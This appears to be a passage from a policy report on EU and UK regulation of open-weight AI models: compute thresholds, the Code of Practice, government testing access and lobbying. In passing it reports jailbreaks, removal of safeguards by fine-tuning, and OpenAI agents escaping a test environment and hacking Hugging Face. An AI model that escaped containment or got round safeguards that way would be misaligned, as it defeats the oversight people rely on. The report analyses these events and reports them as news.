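The factor of six reflects the work of running each token through the model and then adjusting the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The guidelines allow an error of 30% in either direction, but even the low end, about 2.7 × 10^25, is well above the EU's threshold, though the model was below the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order.

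The formula applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only some, such as DeepSeek-V3, the usual estimate counts only the parameters used for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | About 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
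| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

All three Llama models have the same licence. It requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the models to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Very few companies are that large, but the guidelines list this kind of limit as disqualifying. Meta also bans a list of harmful uses, and the guidelines might allow these bans as safety terms.

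The licence makes no difference for the 405B model, because the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. If Meta had released the two smaller models under the MIT licence, it would have to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Under its own licence, it must also provide both sets of documentation. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to choose less restrictive licences, though probably not a strong one for a company with Meta's legal resources.

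Because Meta released Llama 3.1 before August 2, 2025, it has until August 2, 2027 to comply. The 405B model will be three years old by then, and Meta could reasonably argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how poorly the threshold of 10^25 operations tracks capability. R1 was better at mathematics and programming than Llama 3.1 405B, but DeepSeek built it on V3, which took about a third of that computation. The additional training used far less than the remaining two-thirds. Since R1 has an MIT licence, DeepSeek qualifies for the exemption unless the Commission designates the model.

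The counting rules leave another gap. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the small model's total under the guidelines. An open-weight imitation of a leading model could therefore stay below the threshold while having many of that model's abilities. The Commission admits that training compute is an imperfect proxy, but prefers it because developers can estimate it easily.

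The rules for people who modify a model are also generous. Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which normally means using more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Removing safeguards takes so little computation that it is unlikely to reach this threshold on its own.

This addresses Stability AI's complaint about treating every fine-tuned model like a new one. It also means that only the original developer has duties concerning the modified model's systemic risks. The Commission reasons that a developer can't foresee what a very large modification would do, which suggests that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards.

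### What the Code of Practice asks of developers who publish weights

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how developers can meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. Markus Anderljung, who co-led the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of the vice-chairs responsible for the chapter. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance another way, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

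Before releasing a model, signatories assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must try to draw out dangerous abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could. For an open-weight model, this should include fine-tuning it for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did when testing gpt-oss.

Signatories then compare the results with risk levels they defined in advance, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Their safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and suit how they plan to release the model. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse, monitoring inputs and outputs, and widening access in stages, which can mean not publishing the weights at first.

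For a company that publishes weights, filtering the training data is the most durable of these safeguards. If filtering doesn't reduce the risk enough, the company can only delay or cancel publication. The Code allows open weights but makes them harder to justify as models become more capable. Each company still decides what risk is acceptable, so a careless developer could set its limit too high.

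Signatories must keep monitoring a model after release. Those that published the weights can collect reports from users, look for the model in known malware, and follow discussions on forums and software-sharing sites. These methods are useful but incomplete, because they can't detect someone running the model privately. Developers must also report serious incidents quickly, within two days for those affecting critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

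The European Commission expects developers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its use after release. Developers who publish a model's weights can assess these risks much better than they can reduce them.

The security duty makes more sense. Signatories must protect the weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. They don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little. The US export rule contained a similar exception, also with a threshold that rises as the weights of more capable models are published.

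Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta has not signed it. Google, Mistral and OpenAI publish some of their weights, so the Code is evidently compatible with open releases.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, published by the Commission, it can now demand information and access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to start with informal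 technical discussions.

A recall can work for a closed model, but it can't remove copies of an open-weight model from other people's computers. The Commission can still fine the developer, which gives large companies with European business a reason to be careful before publishing, but is much less of a threat to a small laboratory with no sales or staff in Europe.

Under the exemption, a Chinese developer of an open-source model below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't need an EU representative. If the Commission later suspects that the model is more dangerous than its training compute suggests, it may have nobody in Europe to ask for information.

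For open weights, the Commission would need to act before release, and its power to do so is uncertain. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The developer's duties may therefore begin only when it offers the model to others. The Commission reads the Act more broadly and considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the main training run.

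This dispute arose over closed models that broke out of their test environments, but it matters even more for open ones. Uploading weights to a public site counts as placing the model on the market, so on the narrow reading the developer's duties begin just as it loses control of the weights.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other developers received requests, but the Commission has not published the full list. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*); both companies keep their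 best models closed.

The AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more. A Pour Demain report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Evaluators can test an open-weight model without its developer's cooperation, as CAISI showed with GLM-5.2, so even a small team could do a lot of testing on models that are already public.

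### The Digital Omnibus and fake sexual images

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists no change to the open-source exemption, and the text of Article 53 is unchanged.

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images if the developer has not taken reasonable safety measures. The Act's open-source exemption does not apply to banned systems.

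The ban addresses the best-documented harm from open weights, a harm that the rules for general-purpose models largely miss. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 8 × 10^22 operations, if the chips ran at the speed and efficiency that the European Commission assumes for a similar image model. That is just below the 10^23 operations at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose.

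The ban will be easier to enforce against websites and apps, and the people who offer them, than against weights, because it applies to systems. A bare model file may not count as a system until someone adds software to run it. The amending law suggests safety measures including training-data filtering, refusal training, and filters on prompts and outputs, but only the first two are part of the model.

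### Disputes over the definition and the threshold

Supporters of open source have criticised the exemption both for offering too little and for being too easy to claim. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, describes the exemption as largely formal and the Act's definition of open source as minimal. It raises concerns about "open washing", in which companies call a model open while withholding much of what others need to study or rebuild it, and cites LLaMA and a Mistral model as examples.

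The guidelines disqualify licences like Llama's, but they don't require developers to publish training data or code, so a company can qualify without releasing enough for others to reproduce its model. Requiring both would make the open-source label more meaningful, but fewer developers would qualify, and some would probably publish less. Since the exemption removes only documentation duties and the need to appoint a representative, a stricter definition might bring little benefit to the people asking for it.

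Safety organisations have concentrated on enforcement. SaferAI, which helped organise an open letter to the Commission before August 2026, wants officials to use their powers early and focus on the few developers with the most capable models. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that officials should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because there has been no visible warning. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports similar criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

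That focus is sensible, because the exemption already excludes models with systemic risk. The bigger safety problem is where the compute threshold is set. R1 qualified for the exemption although it was more capable than a model above the threshold, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Lowering the threshold would cover more such models, but it would also regulate many harmless ones. Using the power to designate individual models would be more precise, provided the AI Office tests them quickly.

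The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but gave less priority to the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If it raised the threshold to 10^26 without improving those criteria, a developer could publish a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B under the MIT licence and need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

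## UK frontier AI policy: voluntary commitments and access for government testers

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Since 2023 its governments have advised developers on how to release powerful models but left the decision to them, and have set up an institute to test the models. A company in the UK can publish the weights of a general-purpose model without telling the government.

British policy documents focus on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Officials have applied this definition loosely, and the testing institute has covered open-weight models from the start, although most of them trail the best closed models by a few months and so would not strictly qualify.

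### A menu of safety practices

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on October 27, 2023, three days before Biden signed his executive order and just before the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It collects nine groups of practices that companies were already following or that researchers had suggested. The government described it as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and did not require them to adopt any of the practices.

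The paper deals with irreversibility more directly than Biden's order did. It divides deployment into steps, from use inside the company to public release through an API, and classifies publishing the weights as "irreversible deployment". It advises companies to take small or reversible steps before large or irreversible ones, so that they notice harm while they can still act, and to decide in advance which test results would make them add safeguards or stop. A company following this advice might offer a model through an API and still conclude that publishing its weights was too dangerous.

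The government accepted that, because releasing a model's weights can't be reversed, some models should not be released openly even after attempts to make them safer. But it wrote that the benefits to researchers may sometimes outweigh the risks, and it gave companies little help in deciding when they do. One suggested limit is a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. Unlike NTIA's three conditions, this doesn't specify what to compare the model with, and a company could reach very different answers by choosing web search, closed models or earlier open ones.

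Most of the advice on misuse is for hosted models. Developers should filter inputs and outputs, keep usage logs long enough to investigate serious abuse, check the identity of customers who want riskier features, and practise withdrawing a model quickly. The government acknowledged that a company that publishes its weights cannot use many of these methods, although it can still try to enforce its licence.

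Two other suggestions suit open weights better. A developer can remove material on weapons from its training data. It can also delay a release until defenders have the tools they need, roughly as Z.ai later did with GLM-5.3.

The UK government warned that merely possessing some models may be dangerous, because the company may be unable to stop intruders from stealing the weights. It recommended staff vetting, continuous monitoring, and physical and digital protection of the weights. These recommendations went further than the commitments the White House had obtained from companies in July.

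### What ministers thought of open models

The day before the paper came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech that the UK would not rush to regulate AI. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed to on November 1, gives developers of frontier AI a particular responsibility for safety but takes no position on publishing weights.

*Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which the Government Office for Science published that October, describes five possible versions of 2030. In one, developers release highly capable but unpredictable open-source models, and a mixture of misuse and accidents does serious harm. This scenario also has large potential benefits if people can control the harms. It is a planning exercise, not a forecast, so it doesn't include an estimate of how likely this outcome is.

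Probably the clearest statement of the government's view came from Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, who told a House of Lords committee that if open models could be frozen in their current state, "we would be very much in favour ...". He worried that the next generation would help malicious people. His view is close to that of Seger and colleagues. But nobody can freeze open models, and Camrose did not propose a point at which the government would stop supporting their release.

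Ministers have since encouraged ordinary uses of open models and software. In May 2024 the government's AI Safety Institute published Inspect, its software for testing models, under an open-source licence. In July 2025 the government announced a fellowship, funded by a $1 million grant from Meta, to bring engineers into the civil service to build tools with open-source AI. Neither step included guidance for developers on handling a model that might help someone make a weapon.

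### The Lords ask "Open or closed?"

Camrose was answering questions from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its report *Large language models and generative AI*, published on February 2, 2024. The committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and devoted a chapter to whether the government should favour open or closed models.

The committee noted that the witnesses' interests partly shaped their arguments. Microsoft and Google supported open technology in general but thought powerful open models needed more safeguards. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes weights, blamed weak competition policy for leaving the world with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He wanted ministers to make open innovation an explicit aim. Getty Images, which sells photographs and so had an interest in how developers obtain training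 data, warned against exempting open models from the rules.

Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, pointed out that open-source software had let Google compete with Microsoft, and said that large technology companies now wanted closed systems to avoid similar disruption. The committee cited Ian Hogarth, who led the government's work on AI safety, for the main objection to open models, which is that their developers have fewer ways to recall or fix them.

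Several witnesses rejected the choice. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, which builds open-source AI tools, told the committee not to see the matter as "either/or", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. He added that language models depended on open data, research and software libraries. That is a good reason to protect open research, but it doesn't show that publishing the weights of every finished model is safe.

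The committee recommended making market competition an explicit policy aim without backing either side. It said new rules should not stifle "low-risk open access model providers" and ministers should quickly review the security implications of open models. The structure of British industry influenced this advice. Of roughly 3,170 AI companies in the UK, 60% were micro-businesses and 4% were large. Most would never train a leading model, so they stood to gain from cheap models they could adapt.

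The committee also worried about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies could come to shape the rules through lobbying or because officials relied on a small circle of company experts. The concern remained in 2026, when the chair of the House of Commons science committee objected in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency.

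The committee forecast that open models would multiply but would not overtake the best closed models across a full range of tests within three years. Almost three years later, the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones.

The committee called it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms and asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models. Four days later, the government published its response to a separate consultation on AI regulation. Under this plan, existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, would apply five general principles to AI in their own fields. The government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on the most capable models, but wanted to understand the risks better first. It therefore left the question of open weights to a future law, much as Biden's order had deferred it to a consultation.

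### An institute without powers

The UK government tried to understand the risks mainly by testing models itself. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) created a public body to do this, with a remit covering both open-source systems and those with controlled access. The government argued that companies ran most tests of advanced models themselves and that nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge, for example about weapons, which only a government can use.

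The institute, known as AISI, is not a regulator. The government wrote that AISI would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for any decision to release one. AISI's early warnings could therefore inform a company's decision but not overrule it. AISI also depended on companies for access to closed models.

At Bletchley, leading companies, including Meta and Mistral AI, agreed to work with governments on testing new models before and after release. They did not specify when testers would get access to a model or what the testers could do with it. Politico reported in April 2024 that, of the leading companies, only Google DeepMind had given AISI anything close to pre-release access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained about companies having to meet burdensome requirements in every country.

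AISI published its first substantial results that May. All five language models it tested were highly vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, but AISI did not name them. Withholding the names probably helped keep the companies cooperative, but it also meant that a business choosing between the five models learned very little from the results.

Access improved over the next year. The US and UK institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on tests. In August the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

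In 2025 Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters it uses to block dangerous requests. The testers found a way to disguise such requests, and it worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of fixing the single flaw. This kind of cooperation can work well, but only for a hosted model.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework setting out the risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own limits.

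The signatories included several companies that publish weights, among them Meta, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI, which later became Z.ai. Publishing weights is a form of deployment, so the promise not to deploy a model whose risks are too high applies to these companies too. For them, the promise is arguably stronger than anything in the American executive order, which required companies to report but did not require them to withhold a model.

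Each company that signed the Seoul commitments sets its own limits. Under Meta's framework, published in February 2025, the company would not release a model that could significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack unless it could reduce the risk. Meta decides what counts as significant help and whether its measures are sufficient. Signatories also agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so the commitments do not guarantee AISI access to their models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have since published some of the most capable open-weight models, did not sign in Seoul.

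### What testers need to see

Shevlane proposed structured access mainly as a way to limit what users can do with a model. It can also give trusted outsiders more access to a closed model than the public gets, and much of the research since 2023 is about how much more access they need.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager asked researchers what access they needed and found that ordinary APIs were often inadequate. Researchers wanted to know exactly which version of a model they were using, because an unannounced update can make an experiment impossible to repeat. They also wanted to fine-tune models, compare related models of different sizes, and see more of the calculation behind each answer. Bucknall and Trager proposed special research APIs that would give vetted users these features without handing over the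 weights.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, distinguishes kinds of access an auditor can have to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine and change the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and tested the model.

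| Kind of access | What a tester can do | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the answers | Usually available | Available to anyone |
| Grey-box | Also see part of the calculation, such as the probability of each possible next word | Sometimes available | Available to anyone |
| White-box | Study and change the weights, and fine-tune the model freely | Rarely available | Available to anyone |
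| Outside-the-box | Examine training data, methods and the developer's own test results | Only if the developer shares them | Only if the developer shares them |

Black-box tests can miss rare failures. If a model gives a seriously dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, a tester who sends 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. A tester with the weights can do much better by calculating which small changes to a prompt make the dangerous answer more likely, and repeating this until it appears. Researchers used this method to find strings of characters that made both open-weight and closed models obey harmful requests.

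Fine-tuning also helps testers find out what a model can do. If a model refuses a question about viruses, a black-box tester may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. A few hours of training can remove the refusals and show which is the case. In 2023, the UK government recommended that evaluators be able to fine-tune models securely and use versions without safeguards, because otherwise they cannot fully assess what would happen if the weights spread.

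The objection to deeper access is that it may help someone steal or copy the model. The government warned that letting evaluators download a model increases the chance of a leak. Even partial access can reveal more than a developer intends. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using information about word probabilities from the company's API.

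Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this risk. Auditors could run their analyses on the developer's machines, work in a secure room on its premises, or sign contracts with penalties for leaks. These measures seem practical for an institute with security-cleared staff but are less practical for the many independent researchers who also find flaws. A company can also refuse a university more easily than a government.

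Published weights solve most of the access problem for government testers, since anyone with enough computing power gets white-box access without asking the developer. But AISI may understand some risks better when a closed developer shares its training records and test results than when an open developer publishes only weights.

### Testing an open-weight model before release

AISI can test a published model without the developer's permission, but by then it is too late for the developer to act on a bad result. Testing before release avoids this problem and can be done in several ways.

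| When and how the institute tests | What it can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer lends it the weights before release | What the model can do without safeguards and after harmful fine-tuning | Needs the developer's consent and very good security |
| The developer lets it fine-tune the model on company servers | Much of what harmful fine-tuning adds | The developer may see the tests, and the internals stay hidden |
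| The developer trains a harmful version, and the institute checks the work | Roughly how dangerous the model could become | The result depends on how hard the developer tried |
| It uses a public API that opens before the weights | What the model does in response to prompts | Refusals and filters may hide abilities |
| It downloads the published weights | Almost anything about the model's behaviour | Too late to prevent release |

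The best option is for government testers to borrow the weights. Companies usually refuse because a leak would expose their secrets, but that reason is weaker when the company plans to publish the same weights a month later. A leak would still matter if the tests persuaded the company to change its plans.

The British government has little to offer Chinese developers in exchange for their weights, so it may have to wait for a model to appear on a public API. AISI and CAISI could assess Kimi K3 before its weights were released because it was already available through an API. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, but only its chosen partners could use the model in the meantime.

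A foreign company's API is poorly suited to the most sensitive tests. A government could not safely send secret questions about biological weapons to servers in China, for example. It would have to wait until it had the weights and could run the model on its own machines. Early testing through an API is therefore likely to cover hacking better than biology.

The US government has easier access to American developers, but apparently isn't using it to review open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the Trump administration's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts American open-weight models. If so, the review omits the releases that developers can't reverse. The exemption may do little harm while American open models are well behind the leading models, but it would be a serious gap if one caught up.

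### What AISI has learned about open weights

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. It dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including the creation of child sexual abuse images, which is the best-documented harm from open weights.

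AISI now measures how far open models are behind closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking skills while arguing that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority. AISI researchers also try to make published weights safer, and several of them co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, the study on filtering training data.

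AISI's work on closed models also affects the argument about open ones. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they examined, but that this was becoming much harder for some. Experts needed about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

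This weakens the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2024 claim to NTIA that robust safeguards do not really separate closed models from open ones. If misusing a closed model takes hours of expert work and misusing an equally capable open one takes a cheap round of fine-tuning, publishing the open one adds more risk than it would have in 2024. Marginal risk can therefore increase even if open models don't improve, because closed ones become better protected.

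### Selected users first

In 2026 several companies launched models through structured access. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, and Z.ai did so briefly with GLM-5.3. Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users.

These launches resemble the step-by-step deployment that the UK government recommended in 2023. If something goes wrong during the limited release of a closed model, the company can extend that stage or cancel the public launch. A limited release also gives government testers time to examine the model, if the company grants them access.

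The drawback is that the company chooses who benefits. Banks, hospitals and governments benefit from early access to a model that finds software flaws, and those left out may be attacked before they can catch up. The UK is particularly exposed because it relies on foreign models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the country has no general-purpose developer of its own, and cites research showing that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, relative to the US. Smith blames regulation, though a difference of four percentage points between two very different legal systems suggests that other causes matter too.

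The British government is a customer of frontier AI companies. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), pilot projects with frontier AI helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Ministers therefore have good reason to value early access, but also a reason to avoid upsetting the companies that provide it. A legal right to test models would make AISI less dependent on those companies' goodwill.

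### A promised law and a late amendment

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election, it made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. It had not introduced a bill by October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026).

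The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers power to make AI safety regulations, mainly about illegal AI-generated content. Rough found that they had not used it. The bill behind that Act, as introduced in February 2025, also proposed restricting weights directly, by making it a crime to possess or distribute an AI model made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. The government later proposed letting authorised testers check whether ordinary models could produce such images, which testers could not safely do while creating such an image was itself a crime. The ban on models is sensible and narrow, because a model made for that purpose has no legitimate users.

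Pressure for broader rules grew after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In the September letter about Clifford, the science committee's chair also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would legislate "wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. No law required companies to follow this advice, including those about to publish weights. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

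The government then turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and power companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on AI on October 19, with consultation and more detailed regulations to follow. Smith reads the new clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and penalise those that refuse.

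The clause could reach open weights indirectly. If a power company builds a service on an open-weight model, Smith writes, the model and its developer could both fall within the bill's scope as critical suppliers. The developer may not know about this use, since the power company only had to download a file. The government would struggle to inspect a laboratory in Beijing, but it could have more success asking the power company to test or replace the model. Neither measure would affect a criminal using the same weights at home.

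That month, MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models for testing or halt their deployment, and "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release". According to the report, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, or that anyone acts when AISI and the company disagree about the model's safety.

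A power to halt deployment would work on a British company that had not yet published its weights. But the committee observed that most leading developers are in the US and China, beyond the UK's legal reach, and that Chinese companies are publishing more and more open-weight models. The committee wants the government to pursue an international convention on AI safety in 2027, when the UK holds the G20 presidency. The convention would affect the most capable open weights only if China joined it.

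## Which arguments prevailed in government, and why

Between 2023 and 2025, none of the three governments required developers to get permission before publishing the weights of a general-purpose model. Officials drew on all five main arguments about release, but on some more than others. In the table, "adopted" means they based a duty, exemption or recommendation on the argument, and "mentioned" means they acknowledged it but did little in response.

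| Instrument | Nobody can recall weights | Only added risk counts | Closed weights concentrate power | Rivalry between states | Stop harm where it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Partly adopted: its definition disregards safeguards | Ignored | Mentioned, as benefits to innovation | Adopted, for foreign customers of US clouds | Adopted, for DNA orders |
| NTIA report, 2024 | Adopted, as a reason to monitor early | Adopted, as the main test | Mentioned, with doubts | Mentioned, for and against | Adopted, as often the best response |
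| EU AI Act, 2024 | Adopted, for models with systemic risk | Mostly ignored | Partly adopted, in the open-source exemption | Ignored | Adopted, for high-risk and banned uses |
| US export rule, January 2025 | Adopted for theft, not for publication | Adopted, as a rising exemption | Mentioned | Adopted, to keep closed weights from rivals | Ignored |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Ignored | Ignored | Adopted | Adopted, to spread American models | Adopted, for DNA orders |
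| UK voluntary policy, from 2023 | Adopted, as advice | Mentioned, without a baseline | Mentioned | Ignored | Adopted, through existing regulators |

The argument for stopping harm where it happens was the most widely accepted, probably because it places no obligations on the companies that publish weights. The marginal risk argument mattered mainly in the US. The argument that publication cannot be undone influenced more of the policy instruments than one might expect, given that none of them prevents publication.

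There are six plausible explanations for why officials left publication mostly free, and they predict different things for the three governments.

| Explanation | What it predicts | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence | No restrictions until someone shows added risk | Fits until 2025 | Poor fit | Fits |
| Lobbying for open weights | Lightest rules where open-weight developers lobby hardest | Fits loosely | Partial fit | Poor fit |
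| Domestic firms | Each government spares the releases its own firms rely on | Fits | Fits | Partial fit |
| Rivalry with China | Policy changes as Chinese models improve | Fits from 2025 | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Legal obstacles | The US restricts less than Europe | Partial fit | Fits | Poor fit |
| Futility of acting alone | Few restrictions where good models come from abroad | Fits from 2025 | Partial fit | Fits |

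### Thin evidence and the burden of proof

Alan Davidson ran NTIA during its consultation, and his public remarks are the best record of an official's reasons. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), he quoted a venture capitalist's line that "You don't open source the Manhattan Project" and contrasted it with fears about competition if a few companies controlled the most important models.

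NTIA apparently decided early to judge open weights by their marginal risks. On March 21, 2024, six days before comments were due, NTIA head Davidson told a Washington think tank that officials had already learned the importance of focusing on those risks (*National Security and Open Weight Models*, 2024). When the report came out in July, he said the government couldn't yet measure them very precisely. "That's why we have adopted this monitor, but not mandate approach," he said in Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024).

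Uncertainty could also have justified caution, but NTIA let publication continue, partly because a ban would have hindered research and partly out of habit. It said its advice followed longstanding US policies that support wide access to digital technology. Davidson also compared open models with open-source software, which people had come to see as safer because many outsiders could look for bugs. Seger and colleagues had explained the year before why that comparison is weak.

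The mood in Washington had also changed. According to *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (O'Brien, 2024), Davidson recalled "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier and called the report more balanced. The new evidence from that year included the RAND and OpenAI trials, which were too small to rule out a substantial risk, so the mood probably changed more than the evidence justified.

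British ministers responded to the same uncertainty by postponing legislation until they understood the risks better. The EU instead imposed duties on the most capable models, open or closed, without requiring anyone to show that open ones added risk. The explanation also fails for the US after 2024, when the government became more supportive of open weights even as evidence grew stronger that AI helps with computer-based biology and hacking.

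This explanation is well supported for NTIA's report, as long as it includes the decision to put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions.

### Lobbying by both camps

American companies must disclose who lobbied for them, on which topics and at what cost. The blogger cainhillier analysed these filings in bulk in *Feeling the Elephant* for evidence about AI policy, with mixed results. One difficulty is that companies lobby on many topics at once. Axios (2025) reported that a16z spent $650,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, more than OpenAI ($560,000) or Anthropic ($360,000). But a16z's filing listed open-source AI alongside digital assets, financial technology, tax and the annual defence bill.

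Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Much of that presumably had nothing to do with model weights.

Access to officials may matter more than total spending. Meta's lobbyists included former aides to the House Democratic leader and to Senator Chuck Schumer, who was leading the Senate's work on AI regulation, according to Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army*. Bloomberg's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the firm as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional aides. The firm also funds Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates from both parties to stave off AI regulation, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence.

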